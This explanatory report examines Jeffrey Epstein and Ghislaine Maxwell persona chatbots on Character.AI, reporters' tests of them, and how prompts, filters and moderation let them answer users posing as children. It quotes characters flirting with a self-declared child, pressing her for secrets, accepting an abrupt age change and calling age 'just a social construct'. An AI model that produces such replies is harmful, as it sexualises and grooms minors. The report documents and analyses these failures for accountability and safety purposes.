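# The Jeffrey Epstein chatbots on Character.AI

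## Character.AI, its users and the figure of Jeffrey Epstein

Character.AI is an American chatbot service on which people write and publish their own chatbot personas and talk to those published by others. Some users wrote personas of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019, and of his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell. Journalists drew attention to these chatbots in October 2025 and again in March 2026. Barrientos's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios*, part of the March coverage, quotes one Epstein chatbot as replying that "age is just a social construct" when told that the user was underage. Since 25 November 2025, the company has barred people under 18 from open-ended chats with its chatbots.

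### The service

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had met at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021. Shazeer had co-written "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design most later language models are based on, and De Freitas had started the chatbot project that Google later publicized as LaMDA. A public test version of Character.AI opened in September 2022, and six months later investors put in $150 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. In 2024 Google hired the founders back and took a non-exclusive license to the company's technology, a deal worth $2.7 billion according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. Character.AI remained a separate company until it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but the site stayed open.

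*One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023) reports that the founders wanted an open-ended system that people could shape into whatever they liked. People used it to make characters. A *character* is a chatbot persona on the site, usually one that a user has written and published. The creator supplies a name, a picture and a character definition, a text describing the persona's personality, background and manner of speaking, and the company's language model produces the replies. One of the most popular characters in 2023 was "Psychologist", whose picture was a stock photo of a smiling therapist. Its *opening message*, the text that appears before the user has written anything, was "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?"

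The characters varied widely from the start. Metz came across Albert Einstein, about a dozen versions of Elon Musk, twenty of Mickey Mouse, a "kind, gassy, proud" unicorn, and cheese. A character need not be an individual. The "RPG" in "Epstein Island RPG", one of the chatbots that Barrientos lists, stands for "role-playing game", a kind of story in which the player decides what one of the people in it does next. Mike Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, compared the whole site to fan fiction, a long-standing genre in which amateurs write new stories about existing characters. Other characters offered something closer to a service. In a January 2026 complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objected to characters titled "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" that gave minors mental health advice.

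Imitating real people, living or dead, was an ordinary use of Character.AI, and users could create a persona of Epstein the same way they created one of Einstein. In 2023, the company's general safeguard against confusion was a line at the top of the screen that read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!"

Users could also publish *scenes*, which are role-play scenarios with a setting and an opening message. The user enters a situation instead of choosing someone to talk to. One scene in the March 2026 coverage, "Epstein Island Adventure", had a cast that included Donald Trump, Bill Clinton, Maxwell and the former Prince Andrew.

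The site displays an *interaction count* for each character, a running figure for how much it has been used. Barrientos gives hundreds of interactions for a character named "Jeffrey Epstein", 7,000 for "Epstein Island RPG" and nearly 10,000 for "Ghislaine Maxwell". These counts don't show how many people used the characters, because one person can add to a count many times, and a reporter testing a character adds to it too. Press accounts also vary in whether they call the unit messages, chats or interactions. The counts do allow a rough comparison with other characters. By July 2023 users had sent nearly 133 million messages to a single character based on the video game *Genshin Impact*. Even if the two figures count somewhat different things, the Epstein characters were a very small part of what people did on the site.

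### The audience

In March 2026, Barrientos wrote that Character.AI had 3.5 million daily users, mostly teenagers and young adults. That figure dates from January 2024, when the great majority of the site's daily visitors were between 16 and 30.

Later figures are higher. In August 2025 the company claimed 20 million monthly active users, PYMNTS reported. In November 2025, the month the under-18 chat ban took effect, it said more than 6 million people used the service every day, for 70 to 80 minutes on average. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, also gave a figure of 80 minutes, which The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. These numbers all come from the company, which has reason to show investors and advertisers a large and devoted audience. They also describe the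 service before it barred minors from open-ended chat, so they don't reliably show who was using it in March 2026.

Character.AI's users were young by every account, including Metz's in 2023. The Decoder reported that half were women and most belonged to Generation Z or were younger. The company named Generations Z and Alpha as the core of its daily users. Generation Z is usually dated from about 1997 to 2012, so its members were roughly 13 to 28 years old in 2025. Generation Alpha, which follows it, consisted entirely of children that year.

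How many users were minors is harder to establish, because "young" in these statements covers both students and schoolchildren. The most direct figure emerged from the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) cites a press release of 24 November 2026 in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave totals of more than 21 million accounts in the United States and more than 2.1 million registered to minors, or about one in ten. The number of accounts may overstate the number of users, since some people may have left long ago or opened several accounts. The figure for minors could also be too low, because a 14-year-old who signed up with an adult's date of birth would not be counted unless the company had found out.

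### Epstein, Maxwell and the island

Epstein's only conviction, in 2008, covered less than prosecutors had accused him of. Police in Palm Beach, Florida, began to investigate him after a woman reported that he had paid her 14-year-old stepdaughter to undress and massage him at his house. The FBI joined in 2006 and identified at least 35 girls with similar experiences between 2002 and 2005. Federal prosecutors drafted a 32-count indictment against Epstein and two of his employees in 2007 but never filed it. Alexander Acosta, then the US attorney in Miami, approved an agreement that spared Epstein a federal prosecution. In return, Epstein pleaded guilty in a Florida state court to soliciting prostitution from a minor. He received an 18-month sentence and had to register as a sex offender.

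In 2018 the *Miami Herald* published interviews with women who described what Epstein had done to them as girls, and criticized the plea deal. Federal prosecutors in New York then took up the case again, and agents arrested him in July 2019 on charges of sex trafficking minors in New York and Florida. He was already a convicted sex offender, but he died in jail the following month, before he could be tried on the trafficking charges. Several investigations have concluded that he killed himself.

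Maxwell, a British socialite and Epstein's close companion for years, did stand trial. A federal jury in New York convicted her in December 2021 on five of six counts, including sex trafficking of a minor, and a judge sentenced her to 20 years in prison in 2022.

Prosecutors accused Maxwell of helping Epstein to recruit and groom girls. *Grooming* means building a child's trust, secrecy and dependence in order to abuse the child. For example, a man might befriend a lonely 12-year-old online, tell her she is mature for her age, persuade her that her parents would not understand their friendship, and only then ask for pictures or a meeting. Each step before the request may look harmless on its own, but the purpose behind them makes them grooming. The word is therefore a little awkward for a chatbot, which cannot meet a child and has no plan of its own to do so. Critics who speak of characters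 grooming minors are referring to the text of the conversation, which can follow the same course as a groomer's messages.

"Epstein's island" is Little Saint James, a small private island that Epstein owned in the US Virgin Islands. After his death, the territory's attorney general alleged in a civil suit that he had brought girls and young women there to abuse them. In popular retellings, powerful men joined him there, and many people have speculated about a supposed "client list" of those men. FBI investigators found no evidence of such a list. The jokes and role-play scenarios about the island draw more on these stories than on court findings.

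### The files and the jokes

Epstein was already a subject of internet humor in 2019, the year he died. The phrase "Epstein didn't kill himself" spread that autumn as people added it to the end of unrelated comics and infographics. A much larger wave of jokes came with the *Epstein files*, the documents, images, videos and emails that investigators had gathered about him and his circle. In November 2025 Congress passed and President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the Justice Department to publish the files. The department released a fairly small batch in December, then about 3 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images on 30 January 2026.

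The size of the release gave people plenty of material for jokes, including mentions of video games teenagers know, such as *Fortnite* and *Five Nights at Freddy's*. A *Fortnite* account with the same name as Epstein's YouTube account fed a rumor that he was still alive and playing, until the game's official account explained that a player had renamed an existing profile. Generative AI made it easy to produce videos of Epstein dancing in a navy quarter-zip sweater. Other people professed ironic admiration for him or built games about him. Teachers in Wake County, North Carolina, found their students playing *Five Nights at Epstein's*, in which the player is trapped on his island and has to survive. Meanwhile, lawyers for more than 200 alleged victims were asking federal judges to take down the Justice Department's website because it had exposed the names of women who had never come forward.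 Critics said the memes minimized what the victims had suffered.

The titles on Character.AI seem to come from the same humor. One scene was called "BRR BRR PATA PIMA WITH EPSTEIN AND DIDDY", which combines a nonsense phrase from a meme popular with children with the names of Epstein and the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. Its creator probably wanted a laugh, or clicks from people who would get the reference. Some creators of Epstein characters may have had no sexual interest in children and no intention of luring them. But a conversation may not have stayed as silly as its title, which reveals little about the character definition and even less about what the model would write.

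A lawsuit in California accuses another company, Roblox, whose gaming platform is popular with children, of having hosted games about Combs and about escaping from Epstein's island, according to Court Watch. The suit concerns an 11-year-old girl who, it alleges, met a stranger on Roblox who groomed and sexually assaulted her. The Epstein games did not necessarily lead to the assault, but the case shows why such material alarms people more on a platform full of children.

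The files explain the abundance of Epstein jokes in early 2026, but not the existence of Epstein characters, which are older. "Bestie Epstein", the character at the center of the October 2025 reporting, logged nearly 3,000 chats and came to light a month before Congress voted. Others existed by 2024, when the company took down characters of Epstein, Harvey Weinstein and Eva Braun after a San Francisco news site asked about them, as Gazetteer's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators* records. A spokesperson said at the time that the company moderated characters "both proactively and in response to user reports".

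## What reporters found between October 2025 and March 2026

Three newsrooms appear to have tested Epstein characters in these months: the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in October 2025, the British newspaper *Metro* some time before 9 February 2026, and the technology site Futurism around 13 March 2026. Each time, someone wrote to a character as an ordinary user would, gave an age below 18 and noted the reply. The accounts of *Metro*'s and Futurism's tests are second-hand, and the outlets that retold them left out important details and did not make clear whether a real child was typing.

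### "Bestie Epstein"

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a nonprofit newsroom in London, published its story on Character.AI in October 2025, before the company announced the under-18 chat ban on October 29. The reporter, Effie Webb, found "Bestie Epstein", which was the one character other outlets picked up. She also found characters that imitated alt-right extremists, school shooters and submissive wives, and others named after real people, including Anne Frank and the British far-right activist Tommy Robinson.

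Webb, an adult, told the character that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her, Fortune (2025) reported. It also pressed her for her secrets, according to TBIJ. Although a "bestie", or best friend, might ask for secrets innocently, this request came during a flirtation, from a character named after a man who abused girls, and after the user had said she was a child. Getting a child to confide is also one way groomers build trust. The TBIJ newsletter that introduced the story was written by a parent of two who remembered being so lonely as a teenager that having somebody to share secrets with would have been a relief, and who thought a Character.AI chatbot "might've been just the thing".

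Webb gave her age in the conversation, which is different from registering an account as a child's. In October 2025 Character.AI still allowed users aged 13 and over, but since December 2024 it had used a separate, more restricted model for those under 18. The same character might therefore have replied differently to a 14-year-old who had registered with her real age. If Webb was using an adult's account, her test is good evidence of what a child who had lied about her age could encounter, but weaker evidence of what teenagers registered as under 18 could encounter.

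"Bestie Epstein" had logged about 3,000 conversations. On 29 October, Fortune reported more than 3,000 and NewsX (2025) nearly 3,000, both relying on TBIJ's reporting. One of them may have rounded, or the count may have risen between two visits to the page. Character.AI later took down several of the characters that TBIJ had flagged, including "Bestie Epstein", so it was no longer on the site when the criticism resumed in 2026.

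### The account that was nine, then 18

On 9 February 2026, ten days after the Justice Department released most of the Epstein files, the American celebrity news site RadarOnline published *How Internet is Being Filled With Vile Chatbots*. It reported "around 20" Epstein characters on Character.AI. Several had misspelled names, such as "Jeffrey Epsten".

RadarOnline presented this as its own exclusive investigation, but *Metro* probably did the work. The article credits *Metro* only for a statement from Deniz Demir, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, which ended with the promise, "we will remove the characters you shared". Demir was addressing *Metro*, so *Metro* must already have sent the company a selection of characters. That makes *Metro* the likeliest source of the count and the test conversation too. RadarOnline itself attributes part of the findings to unnamed "investigators".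 It also illustrated the article with a picture of an Epstein chatbot from TBIJ's account on X, so a reader could easily conclude that the picture showed the characters from October.

The character "Jeffrey Epsten" greeted the tester with an invitation to "Love Island" to watch girls. Asked what that meant, it described a day at the beach and called it "Strictly PG-13 fun!" According to RadarOnline, the tester's account listed the user's age as nine. The character did not object at first, but later remarked that the user was "a bit young for this island". After the tester changed the age to 18, the character welcomed the user to the island.

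Unlike "Bestie Epstein", this character treated the user's age as an obstacle, but only until the user gave a different one. The user's switch from nine to 18 in the middle of the conversation was good reason to doubt the new age, but the character's reply showed no sign of doubt.

It is unclear from the phrase "listed its age" where the tester entered the age of nine. RadarOnline also writes that the characters were open to users who declared that they were over 13, so a sign-up form with that rule should have rejected a nine-year-old. The tester may have typed the age into the chat or a profile, which would fit how quickly the character reacted to the correction. In that case the fault lay in the character's replies. If the sign-up form accepted a nine-year-old, the company's age check also failed.

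RadarOnline may have revived findings from 2025 for its February 2026 article because the newly released files had put Epstein back in the news. The article describes the Epstein characters as freely available to 13-year-olds, which fits the weeks before the under-18 chat ban of November 2025 better than it fits February. RadarOnline also calls the European Union's AI Act "forthcoming" and expects it to impose requirements "by 2026", although 2026 had already begun.

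This is not conclusive, because teenagers could still hold accounts after the ban, though not chat, and a careless writer could have taken the figure of 13 from the service's general terms. But until the date of the test is known, the test is not evidence that the ban failed. A conversation from October or early November 2025 would show only how the service worked while minors could still chat.

### "Epstein Island" and the reply about age

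Futurism's article does not have this dating problem. AInauten News' *Character.AI Is Hosting Epstein Island Roleplays Scenarios and Ghislaine Maxwell Bots* (2026), an automated summary dated 13 March, cites only Futurism. By 17 March, Barrientos had published an account on the consumer technology site Gadget Review with the same remark about age and the same subjects. Barrientos does not mention Futurism, but the article shows no sign of independent testing. This account and Futurism's therefore probably come from the same investigation, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than that of two independent reports.

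According to AInauten News, the characters were publicly accessible and Character.AI had not automatically blocked or restricted them. "Ghislaine Maxwell" was the most used, according to Barrientos's interaction counts, ahead of "Epstein Island RPG" and far ahead of "Jeffrey Epstein". Barrientos objects that the chatbot sexualized Maxwell, and describes its persona as hedonistic and dismissive toward "lower-status people". Its creator may have intended an amusing villain, but the persona also plausibly reflects how a recruiter might regard the girls she was recruiting.

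One of the scenes was titled "EPSTEIN 8TH MARCH". If that is when a user posted it, it appeared five days before the AInauten summary and long after the company had removed "Bestie Epstein". The title may refer to something else, and Barrientos does not explain it.

The reply that made the story spread was reported in two versions. AInauten News quotes it as "But age is just a social construct, isn't it?" Barrientos quotes "But age is just a social construct…" followed by "We operate beyond constructs here." The versions are compatible, since the ellipsis could stand for the missing "isn't it?" Neither includes what came before or after, so a reader can't tell whether the character was flirting, inviting the user to the island or delivering a villain's speech. Even on the mildest reading, the remark is a bad one to send to a child, because it presents her age, the reason for an adult to stop,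 as a mere convention.

Barrientos writes that "an underage user" told the character their age, while AInauten News writes that the character was responding "to reporters". AInauten's version is more likely, because Futurism's staff had investigated Character.AI for years by talking to the characters themselves. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one such conversation from late 2024, in which the reporters told a suicide-themed character that they wanted help from other people and it discouraged them from calling a crisis line.

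The ban also suggests that a reporter received the reply. In March 2026 an account registered to a minor should not have been able to hold an open-ended chat, so the recipient was probably using an account that the company took for an adult's. A reporter would naturally have had one. A child could have got one by giving a false date of birth, but would then have had to pass the conversation on to a newsroom, and neither news report mentions that.

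So the "underage user" was very likely a reporter posing as one. The reply still shows how the character behaved, and a child who had signed up as an adult could have received something like it, but it is not evidence that any child did.

Elsewhere in the article, Barrientos writes that youth accounts could still open scene descriptions and generate images. The investigation may therefore have used an adult's account for the conversation and a minor's account for these other features. Neither retelling establishes that Character.AI let a registered child chat with an Epstein chatbot in March 2026.

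### Where "about 20" comes from

The count of about 20 Epstein characters and one character's remark that age is a social construct come from different reports. RadarOnline gives the count but doesn't mention the remark, while AInauten News and Barrientos include the remark but give no total. An account that credits both to one team of reporters has most likely merged *Metro*'s findings with Futurism's.

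The merger changes what the number means. "Around 20" is how many somebody found on one occasion, possibly before the ban and certainly before Demir promised to remove the characters that *Metro* had shared. It is not an estimate of how many were on the site in March, when the true number could have been lower or higher. The count may have been incomplete even when it was made. A search by name will miss a persona with an unexpected spelling, and the count seems to leave out Maxwell and the island scenes.

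Barrientos adds a smaller confusion by writing that TBIJ had flagged "identical Epstein bots" in October 2025. Character.AI had taken down "Bestie Epstein", and none of the characters Barrientos names in March has that title. The March characters were of the same kind, which is a serious enough complaint, but "identical" suggests, without support in the reporting, that the company had left up the very characters it had been warned about.

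The mix-up also hides how differently the characters behaved. "Bestie Epstein" carried on after the user said she was a child. "Jeffrey Epsten" objected to a nine-year-old, then accepted an unbelievable correction. The character in the March coverage explained away the user's age. Each example is a single exchange a journalist chose, presumably because it was alarming. Language models' replies vary between conversations, and the retellings don't record how often testers got a refusal, so these examples show that such replies occurred but not how often.

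### The critics and the company's answers

Most of the criticism from named people dates from October 2025 and concerns TBIJ's findings. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded the 5Rights Foundation to campaign for children's rights online, called Character.AI's practices "indefensible" and "criminally careless", NewsX reported. Andy Burrows, a British online safety campaigner, said of the notices that label characters as fictional, "Those warnings are nowhere near enough."

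Burrows has a strong point in the case of Epstein. A notice of that kind only guards against believing the character is real. A girl who talks to "Bestie Epstein" may know that Epstein is dead and that software is writing the replies, but the character will still have flirted with her and asked for her secrets.

Character.AI responded in October that it invested "tremendous resources" in safety, citing its self-harm prevention tools and its features for minors. On 29 October it announced the ban. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project and a lawyer for several plaintiffs suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" in a statement to Fortune. But she said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so, and had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people psychologically. Jain had a professional interest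 in criticizing the company, but it could not enforce the ban without a way to verify ages.

In the February coverage, Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of Britain's National Association for People Abused in Childhood, objected on behalf of survivors. RadarOnline's other critics are anonymous. One of them, described as an AI ethics researcher, claims that teenagers build some of these "digital clones" and that others are generated automatically, but the article offers no evidence for this. Demir briefly explained to *Metro* how the company moderates characters and promised to remove the ones in question. There is no record of whether the company did so.

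In March, most of the criticism came from the people writing the articles. Barrientos accused Character.AI of ignoring repeated warnings from the media and treating the safety of young users as an afterthought, and wrote that a platform whose AI tells children that age doesn't matter has become an "enabler". AInauten News called it a "total failure". Kidron and Burrows had made their remarks months earlier, before the ban took effect, though the remarks also fit some of these later findings.

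The company removed characters after TBIJ's inquiry in October, as it had after Gazetteer's in 2024, and promised *Metro* it would do so again, so "ignoring" is not quite the right word. A better-founded complaint is that other Epstein characters were on the site each time a reporter went back to look.

Character.AI seems not to have responded publicly in March. Barrientos writes that the company had not responded to "recent inquiries" about the characters, but doesn't make clear whether Gadget Review or another newsroom had sent them. The company may have replied to Futurism later.

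| Report | Established | Reported second-hand | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBIJ, October 2025 | An adult reporter told "Bestie Epstein" that she was a child; the character kept flirting and pressed her for secrets | About 3,000 conversations; the company later took the character down (Fortune, NewsX) | The age on the reporter's account |
| *Metro*, before 9 February 2026 | The story was in circulation by 9 February | Around 20 Epstein characters; one objected to an age of nine and accepted 18; the company promised removals (RadarOnline) | The date of the test; whether *Metro* made the count, as seems likely; where the tester entered the age; whether the removals followed |
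| Futurism, about 13 March 2026 | Epstein characters were again in the news after the under-18 chat ban had taken effect | Counts from hundreds to nearly 10,000 (Barrientos); the "social construct" reply, which went to reporters (AInauten News) | Which Epstein character produced the reply; the rest of the conversation; the total number of Epstein characters; whether the company ever answered |

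## How a character comes to answer a child in this way

### What the creator writes

A character's creator gives it a name and an opening message, and can add a short description that appears under the name. The creator defines the character in two more fields, which hold up to 500 and 32,000 letters. Since 2026 creators have also been able to add locations, history and backstories through a feature called Lorebook, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

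Many creators leave most of this space empty. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Their program visited the creators on the homepage, then the users those creators followed, and so on, recording up to five random characters from each. Only 33% of the characters had any text in the 500-letter field, and only 4% had any in the larger one. The second figure may be too low, because the program could record only what the site displayed, and *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) notes that most profiles on such platforms hide the full definition. Even so, many characters probably consist of little more than a name, a subtitle and an opening message.

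Lee and Joseph focused on the characters' opening messages and analyzed 2.1 million in English. By their most cautious estimate, a quarter of the characters came from an established fandom, such as Harry Potter or a Korean pop group. Characters of real people accounted for 2.2 billion interactions. The researchers also studied the role each opening message gave the user. Two graduate students each judged 300 random messages, and rated the user as less powerful than the other figures in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. A less powerful user might be "a new student", for example, and the character a bully.

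A user is therefore often in the weaker position before typing a word, and the model continues from there. Lee and Joseph studied how people create characters, not how they use them, so their findings don't show how often conversations turn abusive. Their sample may also lean toward popular and very active creators.

### A pirate and a 12-year-old

When a user sends a message, the service combines the creator's text and the conversation so far into a single text, the *prompt*. In 2024 Character.AI published *Prompt Poet*, a tool for assembling prompts, with an example in the format of its own characters. The example shows the general method, though the live service may have worked differently by 2026.

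Suppose someone creates a character named Captain Saltbeard, with the subtitle "Pirate seeking crew". The definition has two lines: "Saltbeard is loud, vain and generous" and "He never turns away a sailor". His opening message is "Ahoy! Who goes there?" A user named Mia answers, "I am 12".

In the published format, the text the model receives begins with the date, the captain's name and his subtitle. The two lines of the definition come next, each labelled "narrator", as in a play. The captain's greeting follows under his name, then "I am 12" under Mia's. The text ends with the captain's name again and a colon.

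The model continues this text by calculating which words are likely to come next, picking one, adding it, and repeating the process until the reply is complete. Its training material included plenty of adventure stories, so it might produce "Twelve! I was younger than ye when I first went to sea." The line suits a pirate, but nothing in the text marks Mia's age as a fact about the person at the keyboard rather than a detail of the story, like the captain's vanity. Because the model picks words partly by chance, the same prompt can lead to a different reply the next time.

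A developer can train a model to give more weight to a user's age. When a user claims to be a child, the model can learn to drop the role, or at least change the subject, regardless of the story. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, from December 2025, announced written principles of this sort for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17.

The developer can also put an instruction in the prompt, and *Prompt Poet* can make it conditional. One example in its later documentation, which the software security company Socket reproduces, adds an instruction to keep answers short if the user is speaking instead of typing. Another adds sample answers if the user is asking about homework. A similar rule for users who say they are children would be easy to write, as long as the system could detect that statement. The published examples don't include one, though they are only demonstrations.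 Some open with a general instruction to be "helpful and never harmful to humans", but the example in Character.AI's own character format does not.

Alternatively, a separate program can monitor the conversation. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that estimates from several messages whether the user is a minor. The paper presents the estimate as an aid to protective decisions, not proof of age, and recommends human review of uncertain cases.

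On a role-play site, all these methods can confuse a user with the character they are playing. If Mia writes "I am 12," she may be giving her own age or that of the cabin girl she is playing. High school friendships and secret crushes were among the most-used themes in Lee and Joseph's data, so plenty of adults presumably write as fictional teenagers. The difference hardly matters in a story about a sea voyage. If the chatbot character is flirting, the company has good reason to end the scene either way.

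*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes one user's account of a chatbot that began flirting during a role-play and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. This is a single recollection, but it is what one would expect if the system treated the user's age as part of the story.

The child's age can also disappear from the prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so *Prompt Poet* removes the oldest messages first and keeps whatever the developer has marked as permanent. In a long conversation, "I am 12" could drop out while the captain's personality stayed in. This might explain why a character would seem to forget a child's age after an hour. It doesn't explain the "social construct" reply, which directly answered the user's statement.

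### Filters, ratings and second attempts

Character.AI supplemented its model with *classifiers*, programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as sexual content or self-harm. In December 2024 the company described using them to check both users' messages and the model's replies, as Dataconomy's *Character AI makes long delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (2024) reported. If the score is too high, the service can block the message or discard the reply before the user sees it. Blockchain News' *Character AI Kaiju scaling conversational models* adds, second-hand, that the company's Kaiju models had an optional built-in classifier to rate the safety of inputs.

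eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that the competing companion services Chub AI and Nomi did not check inputs and outputs across all their models, and that Chai, another competitor, did not check outputs.

A filter can still miss even obvious things. After the first lawsuit over a user's suicide, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct people to a suicide hotline. Futurism reporters tested it on several suicide-themed characters and found that it rarely appeared, even after they said explicitly and urgently that they were suicidal.

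The conversation also changes with what the user does after each reply. *Character Book*, the company's guide for creators, lists four influences on how a character responds: the creator's settings, ratings from earlier conversations, the user's description of themselves, and the current conversation. Users rate replies with stars, which affect the character slowly, according to the guide. Asking for a different version of a reply has a faster effect. The version the user keeps becomes part of the next prompt, so the conversation can drift toward whatever this user prefers. A reply that the user has edited has the same effect, which is probably why the company restricted editing in its December 2024 changes.

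### Why the model wrote the reply

Epstein's name, the creator's wording and the model's tendency to go along with the user could each have led the model to write that age is a social construct. A filter could then have missed the reply's meaning and let it through. These explanations could all be true at once, and I don't know how much each contributed.

A creator may have needed to supply only Epstein's name, since the model's training material almost certainly included years of news about him. But *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes language models worse at playing morally dark characters convincingly. A model with strong safety training might have produced a tame Epstein, or one who told the user to go home.

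The creator's wording could have pushed the model further. Wei and colleagues asked characters on 16 platforms 5,000 difficult questions, including requests for help with crimes. They tested 100 popular and 100 random characters on each platform. An automated judge rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Character.AI's share was the third lowest of the 16 platforms, but still higher than any general-purpose model's.

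Characters who were villains or members of criminal groups gave unsafe answers at a rate over 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Cruel, vain or corrupt characters were about 13 points above the average, and humble or diplomatic ones were about 10 below. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which "villainous" personas increased harmful outputs by 62%. A persona can also make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark.

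These results make it plausible that an Epstein persona would be less safe than a friendly neighbor, but they can't separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, because someone who names a character after a criminal will often describe him as one too. Wei and colleagues also started a new chat for each question, so they did not measure what happens when a user mentions her age in the middle of a story.

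Language models are known to go along with the user, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*. *Character Book* treats a mild form of it as normal: if the user changes the subject, a character may "try to be cooperative and follow their lead". *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* links the habit to agreeable personas in particular. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that chatbots that remembered earlier conversations complied with harmful requests about 7% more often when they also had a persona profile, possibly because refusing would have been out of character.

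This explanation fits the Epstein reply less well than it first appears, because the reply began with "But", as if to brush aside an objection. The published quotations don't include the user's message. The character may have been following her lead if she mentioned her age and carried on with the role-play, but if she raised it as a reason to stop, the character was contradicting her to keep the story going.

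Training for role-play may have made the model less safe before a creator wrote the character. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) tested 95 models before and after additional training to play particular roles. They became better at the roles, but their average score on a safety test fell from 98.46 to 74.78. These results don't show how Character.AI's model behaved, because the company could have added safety training afterward. Blockchain News reports that it trained its Kaiju models for safety before releasing them.

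The reply "age is just a social construct" contains no sexual or violent words and is alarming only in light of the message before it. A filter that looks for explicit words, or scores each reply separately, would probably let it pass. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) pointed to a related difficulty, that malicious intent is hard to tell from parody and satire.

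In a test prompt from *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, a 14-year-old with little money asks what to buy her boyfriend for his 33rd birthday. A word filter would not flag this, because the words themselves are innocent. A system has to connect the two ages to recognize that the problem is her relationship with an adult.

Outsiders could test some of these explanations. They could give the same definition to two characters, one with a notorious name and one with an invented name, to separate the effect of the name from that of the wording. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses a related design, comparing well-known fictional characters with newly invented ones. To measure sycophancy, they could keep the character the same and vary whether the user wants to stop or continue. Each version would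 need many conversations. The reporters described single exchanges with characters whose full definitions they may not have been able to read, so their evidence can't distinguish between these causes.

The filter is harder to examine from outside, because a reply that it checked and passed looks the same as one it never checked. Only the company's records could show which happened.

### The model for teenagers

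Character.AI was facing two lawsuits from families when it announced its under-18 model in December 2024. The model put "more conservative" limits on replies, especially romantic ones, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

According to a version of the company's community guidelines that ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model* archived in May 2026, the under-18 model had additional, stricter classifiers, and teenagers could reach only "a narrower set of Characters". The company had barred minors from open-ended chat almost six months earlier, so the passage may have been left over from before the ban or have referred to features minors could still use.

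Little outside evidence exists on how much a user's age mattered in practice. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared Character.AI's responses to older and younger users, but it had only 15 users in one group and 17 in the other, and it marked none of the differences as statistically significant. It also divided users into thirds by age instead of separating minors from adults.

The service chose the model according to the age it had for the account, and the published descriptions don't mention it switching models when a user gave a different age in conversation. If Mia had signed up with an adult's date of birth, Captain Saltbeard would have run on the adult model, and he would have stayed on it after she told him she was 12 unless some other check had caught her message.

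## How the characters got past moderation

Character.AI's rules already banned much of what the reporters found. The company could have enforced them when a creator submitted a character, in a later review, or after a user complained. In the cases that became public, it usually acted after a journalist or a relative of a victim objected.

### What the rules banned

The company's community guidelines ban "grooming" as sexual content, along with child exploitation imagery, pornography and nudity. ConductAtlas captured this text in May 2026 and found it unchanged in October. Creators also need permission to impersonate public figures or private individuals, according to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*. Those who break the rules can lose their characters or accounts, and the company may report serious cases to law enforcement.

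Character.AI had similar rules well before the Epstein stories. In 2024 Gazetteer quoted terms of service that banned impersonating "any person or entity" and any content that "constitutes sexual exploitation or abuse of a minor".

Applied literally, the impersonation rule would remove a large share of the site's characters. Einstein is dead and can't give permission, and Elon Musk is unlikely to have approved a dozen characters based on him. Gazetteer found characters of Donald Trump, Nicki Minaj and Timothée Chalamet, and couldn't tell how the company decided which ones to allow. Creators and moderators therefore could tell little from the rule about whether an Epstein character was acceptable.

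The ban on grooming is clearer but harder to apply in advance. Many characters consist of little more than a name and a greeting, so the abusive text may not exist until the model writes it in a conversation.

### From the blocklist to removal

Demir, the head of trust and safety, described the company's enforcement in the statement to *Metro* that RadarOnline reprinted. It began with *blocklists*, which are lists of names or words that a platform automatically refuses or flags. Demir said the company used both "industry-standard and custom" lists and regularly expanded them. The industry-standard lists presumably contain terms that many platforms reject, such as slurs, and the custom lists presumably contain names the company added, such as those of notorious killers.

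Demir also said the team moderated characters "proactively", meaning before anyone had complained. ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure* describes a mixture of software and human reviewers. The company published little about how the work was divided between them. Its Safety Center page gave no moderation criteria or thresholds for action, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Framework Disclosure*. An outsider can't tell whether a person looked at every character the software flagged, or only at the most popular ones.

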